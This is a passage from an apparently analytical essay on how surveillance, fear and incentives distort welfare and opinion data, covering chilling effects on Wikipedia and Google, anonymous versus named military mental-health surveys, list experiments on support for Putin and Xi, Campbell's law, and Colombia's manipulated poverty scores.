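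Unfortunately, a bombing would also make people read those articles. Views of the one on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can also be used in bombs, reached 138,363 in April 2013, compared with an average of 49,316 in the months on either side. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found a significant drop in June. That removes the spike, but interest in bombs could have stayed above normal through May and faded in June even without Snowden's disclosures. Monthly totals can't easily separate two events less than two months apart. Daily counts would do better, since fear should cause a drop within days of the first news reports and fading interest should not. The website that supplied the monthly figures also published daily ones.

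It is also unclear how long any effect lasted. Salzberg collected views from July 2015 to November 2018 and found that many months were about as high as the peaks before June 2013. However, his later figures cover all devices, while the earlier ones cover only desktops. Some of the apparent recovery must come from people reading on their phones, and he doesn't say how much.

A chilling effect on Wikipedia is still plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a drop as large as 25%, and even Penney's 10% depends on whether the Boston bombing had already stopped affecting page views. Both sides had tens of millions of page views to analyze, with over a year of data before and after the Snowden revelations. A council that noticed a dip in its survey would have far less data.

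### Searches that people would rather keep private

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's study of Google searches is more relevant to welfare than data on reading about dirty bombs, because it includes personally embarrassing subjects as well as ones that might interest the police. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they followed 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was, distinguishing terms that could get someone into trouble with the government from terms that could cause trouble with a friend. The researchers used popular searches as a comparison.

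Searches fell for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the US government. The fall was roughly 10% in one version of the paper and 5% in the version Penney used. Tucker saw reasons to expect no change. In a note published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), she suggested that the disclosures might have been of limited interest to most people.

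Americans did not cut back on searches for personal subjects such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", Priceonomics reports, but people in other countries did, possibly because American law gave foreigners less protection from the NSA. Someone who searches for "gender reassignment" may be looking for medical help or trying to understand her own life. An analyst who estimated people's needs from these searches would have concluded that fewer people outside the United States had such questions, when some had only stopped searching for answers on Google.

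Google's figures are harder to interpret than Wikipedia's counts. Google Trends publishes an index of each term's popularity relative to other searches, so the index can fall because people search more for other things. But the Google data cover eleven countries, which makes it less likely that one American event, such as the Boston bombing, explains the whole decline.

Accounts conflict on how long the fall lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes the dip in sensitive searches as short-lived, but Marthews and Tucker, quoted by Penney, refer to a "longer-run effect" on users outside the United States. Both could be true if Americans resumed these searches sooner than people elsewhere. If so, an observer who waited for the scare to pass would see the searches return in one country but not in another, and might mistake this for a real difference between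 the two populations.

### Who goes quiet after a reminder?

Experiments avoid confusing the effects of surveillance with those of other events around the same time, because the researcher decides who hears about surveillance and when. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether knowing they are being watched makes people with unpopular opinions less willing to express them. The tendency to keep quiet when most people seem to disagree is called the spiral of silence, because each person who goes quiet makes the majority look larger to the next. Pew Research Center notes that some people had hoped social media would be an exception.

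Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that Stoycheff showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes in Iraq. Thinking about government surveillance made its supporters more willing to speak if they believed most others agreed with them, and less willing if they believed most others disagreed. People who merely tolerated surveillance reacted the same way but less strongly. Together these two groups made up most of the participants.

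The people who approve of surveillance are the ones who adjust what they say because of it. Someone who thinks the government is right to watch for dangerous opinions has a reason to avoid sounding as if he holds one. A company or government therefore can't assume that its data are undistorted because the public has accepted the monitoring. Opinion polls might show falling objection to monitoring while minority views kept disappearing from the data.

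The same thing could happen to unhappiness. Someone who is miserable in a workplace where everybody else seems cheerful appears to be in a minority. If she knows that her employer analyses staff messages for morale, she may write nothing, and her colleagues then see one more person who doesn't complain. Stoycheff did not test this, and what people say they would post about a fictional air strike is only a rough guide to what they would write to a colleague about their own lives. But the mechanism requires only that people think their view is unusual and that someone may hold it against them, whether or not the subject is political.

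When some people fall silent, the total amount of data may not drop the way Wikipedia views did. In Stoycheff's experiment, people in the apparent majority became more willing to speak. If contented staff write more cheerful messages while miserable staff write fewer, the total number of messages could stay the same, and nobody would notice that anything was missing.

### Telling fear from a real improvement

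When people seek help less often, they may need less help, or they may be afraid of being seen seeking it. Some schools use software that scans pupils' searches and messages, partly to find pupils in distress. Suppose that 50 pupils in one school are thinking about harming themselves, and 30 of them look for help on a school laptop. Once they learn that a search can lead to a phone call home, 20 of the 30 stop looking or switch to their own phones. Alerts fall by two thirds. The head teacher could reasonably report that pupils are doing better, and the software's supplier would have an incentive to agree, even though the same 50 pupils are still thinking about harming themselves.

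Pupils who switch to their phones may still find help. Penney acknowledges the same uncertainty about the readers he studied, who could have looked up terrorism on another website. So the harm to people can be smaller than the gap in the data. But all 20 pupils disappear from the school's data whether or not they find help.

The school could borrow Penney's method and compare searches that pupils might be afraid to make with searches they wouldn't mind a teacher seeing. If homework searches held steady while searches about self-harm fell sharply in the week the school announced the software, fear would be a likelier explanation than a real fall in distress. A record that doesn't depend on the laptops, such as hospital admissions for self-harm, would help more. If admissions stayed the same, the school should not believe that distress had fallen by two thirds. In a single school, though, admissions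 would be so rare that the comparison might take years.

People can also disappear from the data because they have left. Suppose a government gives immigration officers access to clinic records, and visits by immigrants fall by 30%. Some patients may be staying away out of fear, while others have left the country. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs a record that frightened people can't easily avoid, such as hospital births, because most women will go to a hospital to give birth even if they would skip a routine check-up. If births to immigrant mothers fell by only 5%, departures would probably explain only a small part of the fall in visits.

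Births are an imperfect guide. They respond slowly, because they follow conception by about nine months, and young families may be more or less likely to leave than older people. School enrolment changes faster, but frightened parents may keep their children at home.

If official population figures come from a survey that the same immigrants have stopped answering, those figures won't distinguish people in hiding from people who have left, either. An analyst who then weights the clinic data to match the smaller population would remove the evidence that anyone was missing. She would need at least one source whose errors weren't caused by the same fear.

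### Can people say whether surveillance silenced them?

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they have avoided a search or a clinic because someone might be watching. American courts have been skeptical of such claims. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case about army surveillance of civilians, the Supreme Court ruled that a "subjective" chill was not enough for a lawsuit without some specific harm. Solove, whom Penney quotes, points out that if courts accept people's word that surveillance deterred them, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but if courts demand proof of what people would otherwise have said, hardly anyone can provide it.

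Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of his terrorism topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He treats this as a sign of concern because they rated the topics' privacy sensitivity at only 2.01 on average. But 2.62 is on the unlikely side of the scale, and the question was hypothetical. People often say they care about privacy and then do little to protect it, so some of those who expected to avoid a topic would probably have read about it anyway.

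People can also underestimate how much being watched affects them. The students in Seymour's camera experiment said the camera had not affected them when it had. Someone who avoids a topic out of habit may no longer think of it as avoidance. And a survey about fear has the same weakness as the council's survey about welfare, because a person who is afraid of leaving a record has good reason not to answer.

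Self-reports are more useful for showing where to look. The 415 raters said they were much more likely to avoid "dirty bomb" (3.45) than "Nigeria" (2.07). Even if both figures are too high or too low, the ranking is probably about right, and it predicts which articles should lose the most readers. Penney, Marthews and Tucker all used ratings this way, and checked them against the behaviour of people who had never seen the questionnaire. Self-reports can also reveal reasons that traffic figures can't, such as whether a patient missed an appointment because she feared the police or because she couldn't afford the bus.

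## Do people claim to be more content than they are?

Many people claim to be more content than they are, especially when an honest answer could harm them. American soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health problems on an anonymous survey as on an official form with their names on it. In a British household survey, where honesty carried much less risk, women rated their lives about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale when they typed their answers into a laptop than when they told an interviewer. People in authoritarian states also overstate their support for the government, although the usual method for measuring this can exaggerate the effect, and supporting a government is different from being happy.

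### Soldiers with and without their names

The US Army asks soldiers about depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other problems when they return from a war. The form isn't anonymous, because the army uses it to connect people with care. In 2008, researchers invited 2,500 soldiers from one infantry brigade to also answer the same questions on an anonymous survey, and 1,712 did. Depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting care were two to four times as common in the anonymous answers as in the official ones. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, says in Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* that soldiers worried about their careers and how others would see them.

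The soldiers chose whether to take the anonymous survey, and those with problems may have been more likely to take it. If the 2,500 soldiers invited were typical of the brigade, this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 788 who declined were well, the rate of problems among participants would be only 1.46 times the rate among everyone invited (2,500 ÷ 1,712).

Anonymity may also make people exaggerate or answer carelessly. *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms*, a study of adolescents, cites research in which anonymity inflated scores, and other research suggesting that it makes people feel less responsible for their answers. But if the anonymous answers are roughly right, between half and three quarters of the soldiers with symptoms hid them from the army. Only 20.3% of those who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable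 answering the official form honestly, perhaps because soldiers who have decided to hide their symptoms feel comfortable denying them.

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) ran a better-controlled comparison for *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* They handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately to British troops in Iraq, so 315 people answered anonymously and 296 gave their contact details. The anonymous group reported more PTSD, including cases just below the usual threshold, but not significantly more of the common mental disorders. *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 3.18 for PTSD. If 3% of identified soldiers reported these symptoms, that ratio would mean about 9% of anonymous soldiers did.

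This makes it risky to compare armies. The main American studies of PTSD are anonymous, while the British ones keep names so that researchers can follow people up. This must account for some of the difference between the two countries' rates, although *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces* argues that British rates would still be lower if every survey were anonymous.

Canada's armed forces screen people three to six months after they return from deployment, and record their names. The share found to have symptoms of PTSD or depression fell from 7.0% to 3.3% between 2006 and 2009, even though conditions in Afghanistan hadn't changed much. *The impact of the military mission in Afghanistan on mental health* treats such rates as almost certainly too low. It also reports that half of those with PTSD symptoms were already in care, which it takes as a sign that people were finding help early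 without the screening.

People already in treatment for a condition have less reason to hide it. Suppose 100 people have PTSD. In a screening, the 25 in care all admit it, and so do a third of the other 75. The screening would then find 50 people, half of them in care, although only a quarter of the 100 are. Concealment would make the health service look twice as good at reaching people as it is.

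Medical records can reveal some cases in which people claim to be more content than they are. Nevin (2009) compared 15,195 American service members' pre-deployment questionnaires with their medical records and found that the questionnaires identified recent mental health diagnoses poorly. But records only help with people who have already told a doctor about their problems.

### An interviewer in the living room

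People tend to say they are happier when someone is listening, even in a household survey, where they have little to fear from an honest answer. From 1996, the British Household Panel Survey measured people's job satisfaction twice in the same visit, once aloud and once on a private paper form. Conti and Pudney (2008) compared 42,480 pairs of answers in *If you're happy and you know it, clap your hands!* The two answers matched in only 45% of pairs. The spoken answer was one point higher in 30% and one point lower in 11%.

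Few people have an exact number in mind for how much they like their job, so some mismatch is inevitable. Random mismatches should roughly balance out, but these didn't. In the full table of answers, people gave a dissatisfied answer (1 to 3) on paper and a satisfied one (5 to 7) to the interviewer in 1,997 pairs, and did the opposite in only 527.

The interviewer also changed the comparison between men and women. In the interview, 21.3% of men and 15.9% of women gave their job a 4 or less, so women seemed clearly more satisfied. On paper, the difference almost disappeared, at 32.1% and 31.1%. Women's satisfaction seemed to have little to do with their pay in the spoken answers, but rose with pay in the written ones. In the published version, *Survey Design and the Analysis of Satisfaction*, Conti and Pudney (2011) conclude that the common finding that women care less than men about wages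 is largely an artefact of how researchers ask the question.

Women also reported higher satisfaction to the interviewer when children were in the room, and lower satisfaction when their partner was. Neither's presence affected what women wrote on the paper form. Conti and Pudney speculate that people hide their satisfaction from a partner to keep a strong bargaining position at home.

The two questions weren't identical. The interviewer's scale had a label for every number, while the paper scale had labels only at the ends. On paper, the question also followed questions about anxiety and difficult subjects such as divorce, which might have put people in a worse mood. So this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from privacy.

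*Survey Design and the Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing* (Holford and Pudney, 2015) has better evidence, because it uses a survey that assigned households to different formats at random. It also covers satisfaction with life as a whole. In 2009, women who answered privately on a laptop rated their lives 0.63 points lower than women who answered face to face. Men rated theirs 0.33 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Among men and women together, 52% chose one of the top two answers on the laptop, compared with 61% face to face.

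The effect is large for women, at about a tenth of the scale. Life satisfaction among students in Delft fell only slightly more than that between June 2020 and March 2021. An analyst who switched from interviews to laptops partway through a study could easily mistake the resulting change for a social crisis.

The figure is tentative, partly because the comparison included only 404 people. A year later, after the survey had moved people to other formats, private answers were only about a quarter of a point lower among those who saw the same fully labelled scale, and the differences between formats were no longer statistically significant. Holford and Pudney suggest that people remembered their previous answer and stuck to it. If so, someone who exaggerated once out of politeness could keep giving the same answer for years.

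Layout also affects answers. In 2011, men rated their satisfaction with their health at 4.70 on a laptop and 5.12 on paper, although both formats were private. For life satisfaction the difference was only 0.12, so layout probably doesn't explain most of the effect on women.

It isn't even clear that people give more cheerful answers when the interviewer is in the room. Dolan and Kavetsos (2016) report in *Happy talk* that people in a large British survey claimed higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face. Holford and Pudney found no significant difference. Sarracino, Riillo and Mikucka point out that in Dolan and Kavetsos's data, telephone answers were also less closely related to people's circumstances. One possible explanation is that people find it easier to say they are fine when the interviewer can't see their home.

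### Does it help if a machine asks the question?

The laptop results suggest that people are sometimes franker with a screen than with a person, but this probably depends on who will read the answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) give a useful way to think about it in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. They argue that people distort an answer only when four conditions hold together:

- They have an audience in mind, which can be an organisation or even themselves.
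- They think the audience could find out or guess their answer.
- They think they know which answer it prefers.
- They expect to pay for giving a different one, whether in embarrassment, money or something worse.

Answering on a laptop keeps people's answers from the interviewer and from a husband or child who might overhear, but not from whoever receives the data. The American soldiers took their official screening on a computer, as Fox News reports, and many of them still hid their symptoms.

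We should expect the same when a chatbot asks employees how they are coping. They might tell it things they would never tell their manager, but only while they believe the manager won't read the transcript. A surveillance-fed optimiser would both ask the question and decide what to do about the answer, so talking to it would give people no privacy from the one audience they had reason to worry about.

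### When cheerfulness is part of the job

Nurses, waiters and call-centre staff often have to show warmth or calm whether or not they feel it. Sociologists call this emotional labour.

Suppose a call centre uses software to score how cheerful its agents sound, and pays bonuses for high scores. Over a year, the average score rises from 60 to 75. If the personnel department uses these scores to check morale, it is measuring a performance that the company pays for, even if the software is accurate and customers are enjoying their calls more. The agents who most need the bonus have the strongest reason to sound happy, so the most worried team could score highest.

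Workers could also come to feel as cheerful as they sound, or the effort could wear them out. The voice scores wouldn't show which had happened. An anonymous questionnaire might, if employees believe it is anonymous. Employers may also influence answers to questions unrelated to work. Blair and colleagues cite research from Russia suggesting that people answering questions about vote buying may be worried about their employer.

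### Saying what the government wants to hear

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" to help explain why the Soviet Union collapsed so quickly. The term means stating a view or feeling in public that differs from the one held in private. If most people dislike their government but each thinks the others support it, the government can look secure until a few people openly protest. Blair and colleagues mention accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many others felt as they did.

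Rulers can't rely on what people say either. A dictator needs to know how popular he is to stay in power, but people are afraid to tell him, and publishing the truth could encourage his opponents.

Preference falsification is harder to notice than silence because it leaves no gap in the data. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* argues that as honesty becomes more dangerous, people move towards the answer the government prefers rather than saying "don't know" more often. A survey in a country where people are afraid could therefore have few missing answers and still be badly wrong.

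### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, researchers can ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's answer. They divide people into two groups at random, then show one group a list of a few harmless items and the other group the same list plus the sensitive item. People say how many items they agree with, but not which ones.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) explain how they used this method to measure support for Vladimir Putin in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* In January 2015, one group of Russians saw the names of three other politicians and supported 1.11 of them on average. The other group saw the same names plus Putin's, and supported 1.92. Because the groups were random, the difference should be due to Putin:

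estimated support = average count with Putin − average count without him = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

So about 81% of Russians supported him, compared with 86% who said so directly. The five-point gap could easily be chance.

The method can fail at each end of the scale. Someone who supports nobody on the list has to answer "none", which reveals that she doesn't support Putin. If she is afraid, she may say "one" instead, which makes Putin look more popular than he is. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when someone agrees with every item, so that an honest count reveals all of his views. That doesn't matter to a supporter of Putin, but it would matter to a critic if the sensitive item were a criticism of Putin.

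*Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016), an earlier article by the same team, works out a worst case for the floor effect. If everyone who said "one" for the list with Putin actually supported nobody on it, his support would have been only 44% or 47%, depending on the list. This assumption is extreme, because when the researchers asked about each politician directly, 27% of people said they supported Putin and none of the three politicians in the first list. Some may have been lying, but it's hard to believe they all were. The team found little evidence that floor effects had distorted the results.

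In face-to-face surveys, interviewers have noticed that people sometimes count the items on their fingers, which shows exactly which ones they agree with.

### Why Fidel Castro matters

By 2021, a list experiment seemed to show that many Russians were hiding their opposition to Putin. In June, 69% of Russians said directly that they supported him, while the list experiment's estimates of his support were 46% and 48%. By then, the security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the police had arrested him when he came home.

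Frye and colleagues then ran what they call placebo experiments, using the method to ask about people Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing. Support for Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba, fell from 56% with a direct question to 34% with a list. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, fell just as much.

| Person | Date | Direct question | List experiment | Gap (points) |
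|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Russians are probably less nervous about Castro than about their own president, so a likelier explanation is artificial deflation, in which people miss items when they count and miss more of them on longer lists. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person supports every politician listed and has a 10% chance of overlooking each one. The average count will be 0.3 too low on a list of three and 0.4 too low on a list of four, so the estimate will be 10 points too low. If the chance rises to 12% on the longer list, the second count will be 0.48 too low and the estimate 18 points too low.

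Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough check, and in June 2022 it leaves 7 points of possible falsification. With lists of statements instead of names, Putin's gap was 29 points and Castro's was 31, which leaves none. Both results have a margin of error of more than 10 points, so there could still have been moderate falsification.

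The results for Navalny also suggest that some people were hiding their views. When asked directly, between 20% and 22% of Russians said they supported him, and the lists gave between 15% and 23%. If the lists undercounted everyone else, they probably undercounted him too. Support for Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate, was 12 points lower on a list than in direct answers. If the lists undercounted Navalny by as much, his real support was between 27% and 35%, and many of his supporters had denied it when asked directly. It would make sense for fear to affect Navalny's supporters more than it affected Putin's ratings, since the police were arresting people who demonstrated for Navalny.

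### China

The Chinese evidence for preference falsification is stronger. In June and November 2020, researchers ran two online surveys in China, each with about 2,000 people. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% said the government worked for the people, and 86% said China's system of government was best. With list experiments, the figures were 65% to 70% for Xi, about 65% for the government and just over 50% for the system.

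Artificial deflation could explain part of these gaps, as it did for Castro. But the researchers also asked whether fear of the consequences kept people from protesting. When asked directly, 8% of those unwilling to protest said yes, or about 5% of everyone. The list experiment's estimate was nearly 40%. Deflation lowers list estimates, so it can't explain why this one was higher than the direct figure.

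Careless answers could also explain the result. Someone who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so random answers pull every estimate towards 50%. This would lower support for Xi and raise fear, as happened here. But more than three quarters of people would have to answer at random to raise fear from 5% to 40%. The researchers had also set aside the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and excluding inattentive people made little difference. Carelessness probably contributed, but it is unlikely to explain most of the result.

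When asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments they were about 20 points less likely to support him. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on direct questions, because the people with the most to fear appeared to be his most loyal supporters. List experiments are imprecise when they compare groups, so the 20 points could be well off, but the pattern appeared in both surveys.

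*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Tannenberg 2018) reports similar evidence from an earlier online survey in China. Its four list experiments showed that people overstated their support for the regime on all four measures. Even these figures may understate the problem, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either, especially if they don't see how it protects them.

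### Most of these biases are small

People don't lie this much about every sensitive subject. Blair and colleagues collected 30 years of list experiments and compared 264 of them with direct questions. The average bias was usually below 10 percentage points. People under-reported selling their votes by about 8 points and showed hardly any sign of hiding prejudice. The main exception was support for authoritarian governments, which people overstated by an average of 14 points across 21 studies. These studies varied so much that the true bias in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from a 14-point understatement to a 42-point overstatement.

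Artificial deflation probably affects these averages somewhat, making overstatement look larger and understatement look smaller. Blair and colleagues found an average bias of 12 points on subjects where researchers expected people to claim too much, and 4 points where they expected people to admit too little. If the real bias were 8 points in both cases and the lists ran 4 points too low, we would see the same numbers. The difference may have other causes, but if deflation is common, people in authoritarian states may be somewhat more honest than the average suggests, and people elsewhere somewhat less honest about their prejudices.

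List experiments also need large samples. With 2,000 respondents, a direct question typically has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question with 2,000. When the expected bias is under 4 points and the sample is 2,000 or smaller, asking directly and accepting a few dishonest answers is usually better.

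### Supporting a government is not the same as being happy

None of these list experiments measured happiness, and people's opinion of the president may not match how content they are. Frye and colleagues used "I am satisfied with my income level" as one of the harmless statements in a list, presumably because few Russians fear being punished for saying they are unhappy with their pay.

Where a government claims credit for its citizens' happiness, someone who says she is unhappy contradicts it, and local officials may have told her what to say. All four of Blair and colleagues' conditions could then hold for an ordinary question about life satisfaction. The overstatement might be more like the Chinese results than the British ones, but we can't estimate its size from evidence about Xi or Putin.

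The experiments that do test life satisfaction come from places where people risk almost nothing by answering honestly. Even there, Holford and Pudney found a 9-point difference in the share of people who gave one of the top two answers. Researchers could try a list experiment with "I am satisfied with my life" as the sensitive item. But Blair and colleagues calculated that a survey of 2,000 people would often miss a bias of 10 points, so it could easily miss one of this size. With a larger survey, researchers might find that a tenth of the population was pretending to be satisfied, but they couldn't tell which people needed help.

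## What happens to a welfare indicator once decisions depend on it?

An indicator usually becomes less accurate once people can gain or lose by it, and the service it measures can also get worse. In Colombia, poverty scores began to cluster just within the eligibility limit for benefits when local officials learned the formula. In the United States, the air in monitored areas is dirtier on days when the monitors are off. The damage can be modest, though. When researchers in Kenya told people how an algorithm assessed them and paid them according to its predictions, the algorithm's typical error grew by 23%.

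The soldiers who hid their symptoms from the army did so to protect themselves, and each affected only their own records. When a budget or a promotion depends on the total, the people who collect and compile the figures also have reasons to change them, and a single official can alter thousands of records.

### Campbell's two laws

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to tell whether government programmes work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make decisions about society, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People usually quote this as one law, but Campbell called it two, and either can hold without the other.

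One of his examples is an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led them to rush interviews and place people badly. When staff were judged by the number of people they placed, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Nobody had to falsify anything, so the counts of interviews and placements could have been accurate even though the service got worse. A clerk who invented ten placements would instead make the figures wrong without changing the service.

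Suppose a council's budget depends on its residents' average life satisfaction. Staff could inflate the score by sending the questionnaire only to pleasant streets. Or they could leave the survey alone and help only the people who are cheap to help. Moving one person from 6 to 7 raises the average as much as moving another from 2 to 3. If the first costs £100 and the second £1,000, the council can raise its score ten times as much for the same money by ignoring the most miserable people. Someone who cares only about total life satisfaction might approve, but if the council's job was to relieve distress, it would be failing.

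Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal", and he limited his claim to the United States, at least initially. His cases show that people corrupt indicators when they have something to gain. They are weaker evidence that corruption rises steadily with use, because he had no measurements of the same indicator at several levels of use.

### Votes and census counts in Chicago

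People in the Chicago area trusted the census but were suspicious of the voting figures, even though the city had elaborate precautions to keep its elections honest. The census had few precautions, and anyone who wanted to could have evaded them. Campbell thought people were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to tamper with them. Hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. For decades, politicians had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each count.

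This comparison can't prove much because it relies on reputations for fraud rather than measurements of it. Campbell also acknowledges that the census missed many young Black men, which shows that figures nobody wants to corrupt can still leave people out. But he makes a good point that the number of precautions around an indicator is a poor guide to whether it has been corrupted, because an institution may have added them after people kept trying to cheat.

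### How a burglar can improve the police's figures

Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source here, described several ways to raise this rate. Officers could leave a complaint unrecorded, or record it only after they had solved the crime. Both were hard to detect because nobody else kept a record of the complaints.

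Officers could also offer a captured burglar a deal in which the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, the lighter his sentence could be. Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to crimes they had not committed.

| What the police do | Recorded burglaries | "Solved" | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record everything honestly | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Leave out 20 hopeless complaints | 80 | 20 | 25% |
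| Also persuade one burglar to confess to 20 burglaries he didn't commit | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The clearance rate rises from 20% to 50% without the police catching anyone else. Leaving out complaints damages the record, but false confessions also damage justice. A burglar who admits to many burglaries, truthfully or not, gets less punishment than someone caught for a single one, and the police have no reason to keep looking for whoever committed the other 20 burglaries.

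Crime rates are vulnerable too. According to studies that Campbell cites, President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown mainly changed the crime figures rather than how much crime occurred, because police left crimes out or recorded them as less serious offences. The homicide rate in the Better Life Index is probably harder to distort than a rate of assaults or thefts would be, because killings are harder to overlook.

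### Teaching the test in Texarkana

In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores improved. An outside evaluator found that they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as better scores on that test, and by that definition they had succeeded. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the score became the goal. Lessons also got worse, since memorising answers took time away from learning to read.

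There were rumours of subtler methods in similar programmes. One was to give the first test in a way that kept scores low, which left more room for improvement. Another was to teach only the children with the lowest first scores. This works because unusually low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose equally able children average 50 on a test, but luck moves each child's score up or down by 10. Those who score 40 on the first test will average 50 on the second even without any teaching, an apparent gain of 10 points.

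A welfare indicator could easily mislead someone who was honestly trying to raise wellbeing. If a system offers help to everybody who reports a life satisfaction of 2 or below, some of them will be having an unusually bad week, and their scores will rise by the next survey even if the help was useless. A comparison group of equally unhappy people who received no help would reveal this, but an organisation whose funding depends on the apparent gains has little reason to set one up.

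Changing the indicator may only change the distortion. According to Campbell, Soviet planners could learn something useful from the weight or number of items a factory produced, until these became official goals. A nail factory with a weight target made its largest nails, while a target for the number of nails favoured the smallest. Even a reform meant to make figures more accurate can go wrong. American commanders in Vietnam began counting bodies on the battlefield because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably high and impossible to verify. The army then judged its units by the count, which gave them a reason to have more bodies to count. Campbell even blames this pressure for Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre, though he cites no source for that link.

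The economist Charles Goodhart published a similar law in 1975. As *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) summarizes it, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This version covers the loss of information, but not Campbell's other claim, that the target can also damage the service.

### When a survey becomes an election

Campbell also made a less famous forecast about opinion surveys. He expected that people would soon have the right to know what an official survey was for, to receive the results and to use them for their own political purposes. He thought that if a government used surveys to judge local services, the surveys would start to resemble elections. Local political organisations would campaign for particular answers, and some would try the equivalent of stuffing a ballot box. People would exaggerate their complaints,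 interviewers would bias the answers more, and the published results of one survey would influence the next.

He expected this particularly in poor, politically well-organised city neighbourhoods, where a wellbeing survey might do the most good and residents have the most to gain from a bad result. The officials who run the services would usually prefer a good one. Two neighbourhoods with identical clinics could therefore get very different scores, depending on whether the residents' association or the clinic's managers had run the better campaign.

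Some evidence supports parts of this forecast. Björkegren and his co-authors cite a study from Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census made people under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to seem less wealthy. People seem to have learned from the question that televisions mattered. Because the false answers appeared in a different survey from the census that prompted them, an analyst who compared the two might find that they agreed and wrongly take this as confirmation that the answers were true.

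People also distort what they report about others. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), a later version of the same paper, cites research in which people changed their reports to favour friends and relatives when they believed the reports would decide who received a grant. So when money depends on the answer, asking someone's neighbours how she is doing may be no more reliable than asking her.

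These two studies support Campbell's expectation that people exaggerate their needs. They don't test his comparison with ballot-stuffing, because nobody in them was running a campaign and neither study measured satisfaction with life or with a service. The evidence from Colombia is better on organised manipulation of a household survey.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, the Colombian government decided to direct more of its social spending to the poor. It sent interviewers to households to collect information about their homes and circumstances, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score. Households below a threshold could qualify for programmes that included health insurance.

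*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found two kinds of manipulation. At first, some local politicians timed the eligibility interviews around local elections. Then the government released the scoring formula to local officials, and a sharp break appeared in the scores exactly at the eligibility threshold.

The break is good evidence of manipulation because honest scores should not produce one. Suppose the limit is 50 points and about 1,000 households should have each score between 45 and 54. If the record has 1,600 households at 49 and 400 at 51, real poverty is unlikely to be the reason, since it doesn't change abruptly at a number that officials chose. Something has probably moved about 600 households across the line. Fraud is even more likely because the break appeared only after officials learned how the formula worked. If the formula itself had caused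 the break, it should have been there before then.

Camacho and Conover also found that the break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This suggests that politicians were using benefits to win votes, not that families everywhere had learned to deceive interviewers. An earlier working paper version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* describes direct manipulation that lowered some households' scores. Families may have played a part too. Björkegren and his co-authors repeat Camacho and Conover's mention of anecdotes about people moving or hiding their possessions, and even "borrowing and lending children".

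The manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to the same account. Some of that money may not have been wasted, since a family just above the limit may be hardly better off than one just below it. But the manipulation also made the scores a worse guide to where poor people lived. A ministry comparing towns would have counted too many eligible households in those with close elections, and might have sent more help there as a result.

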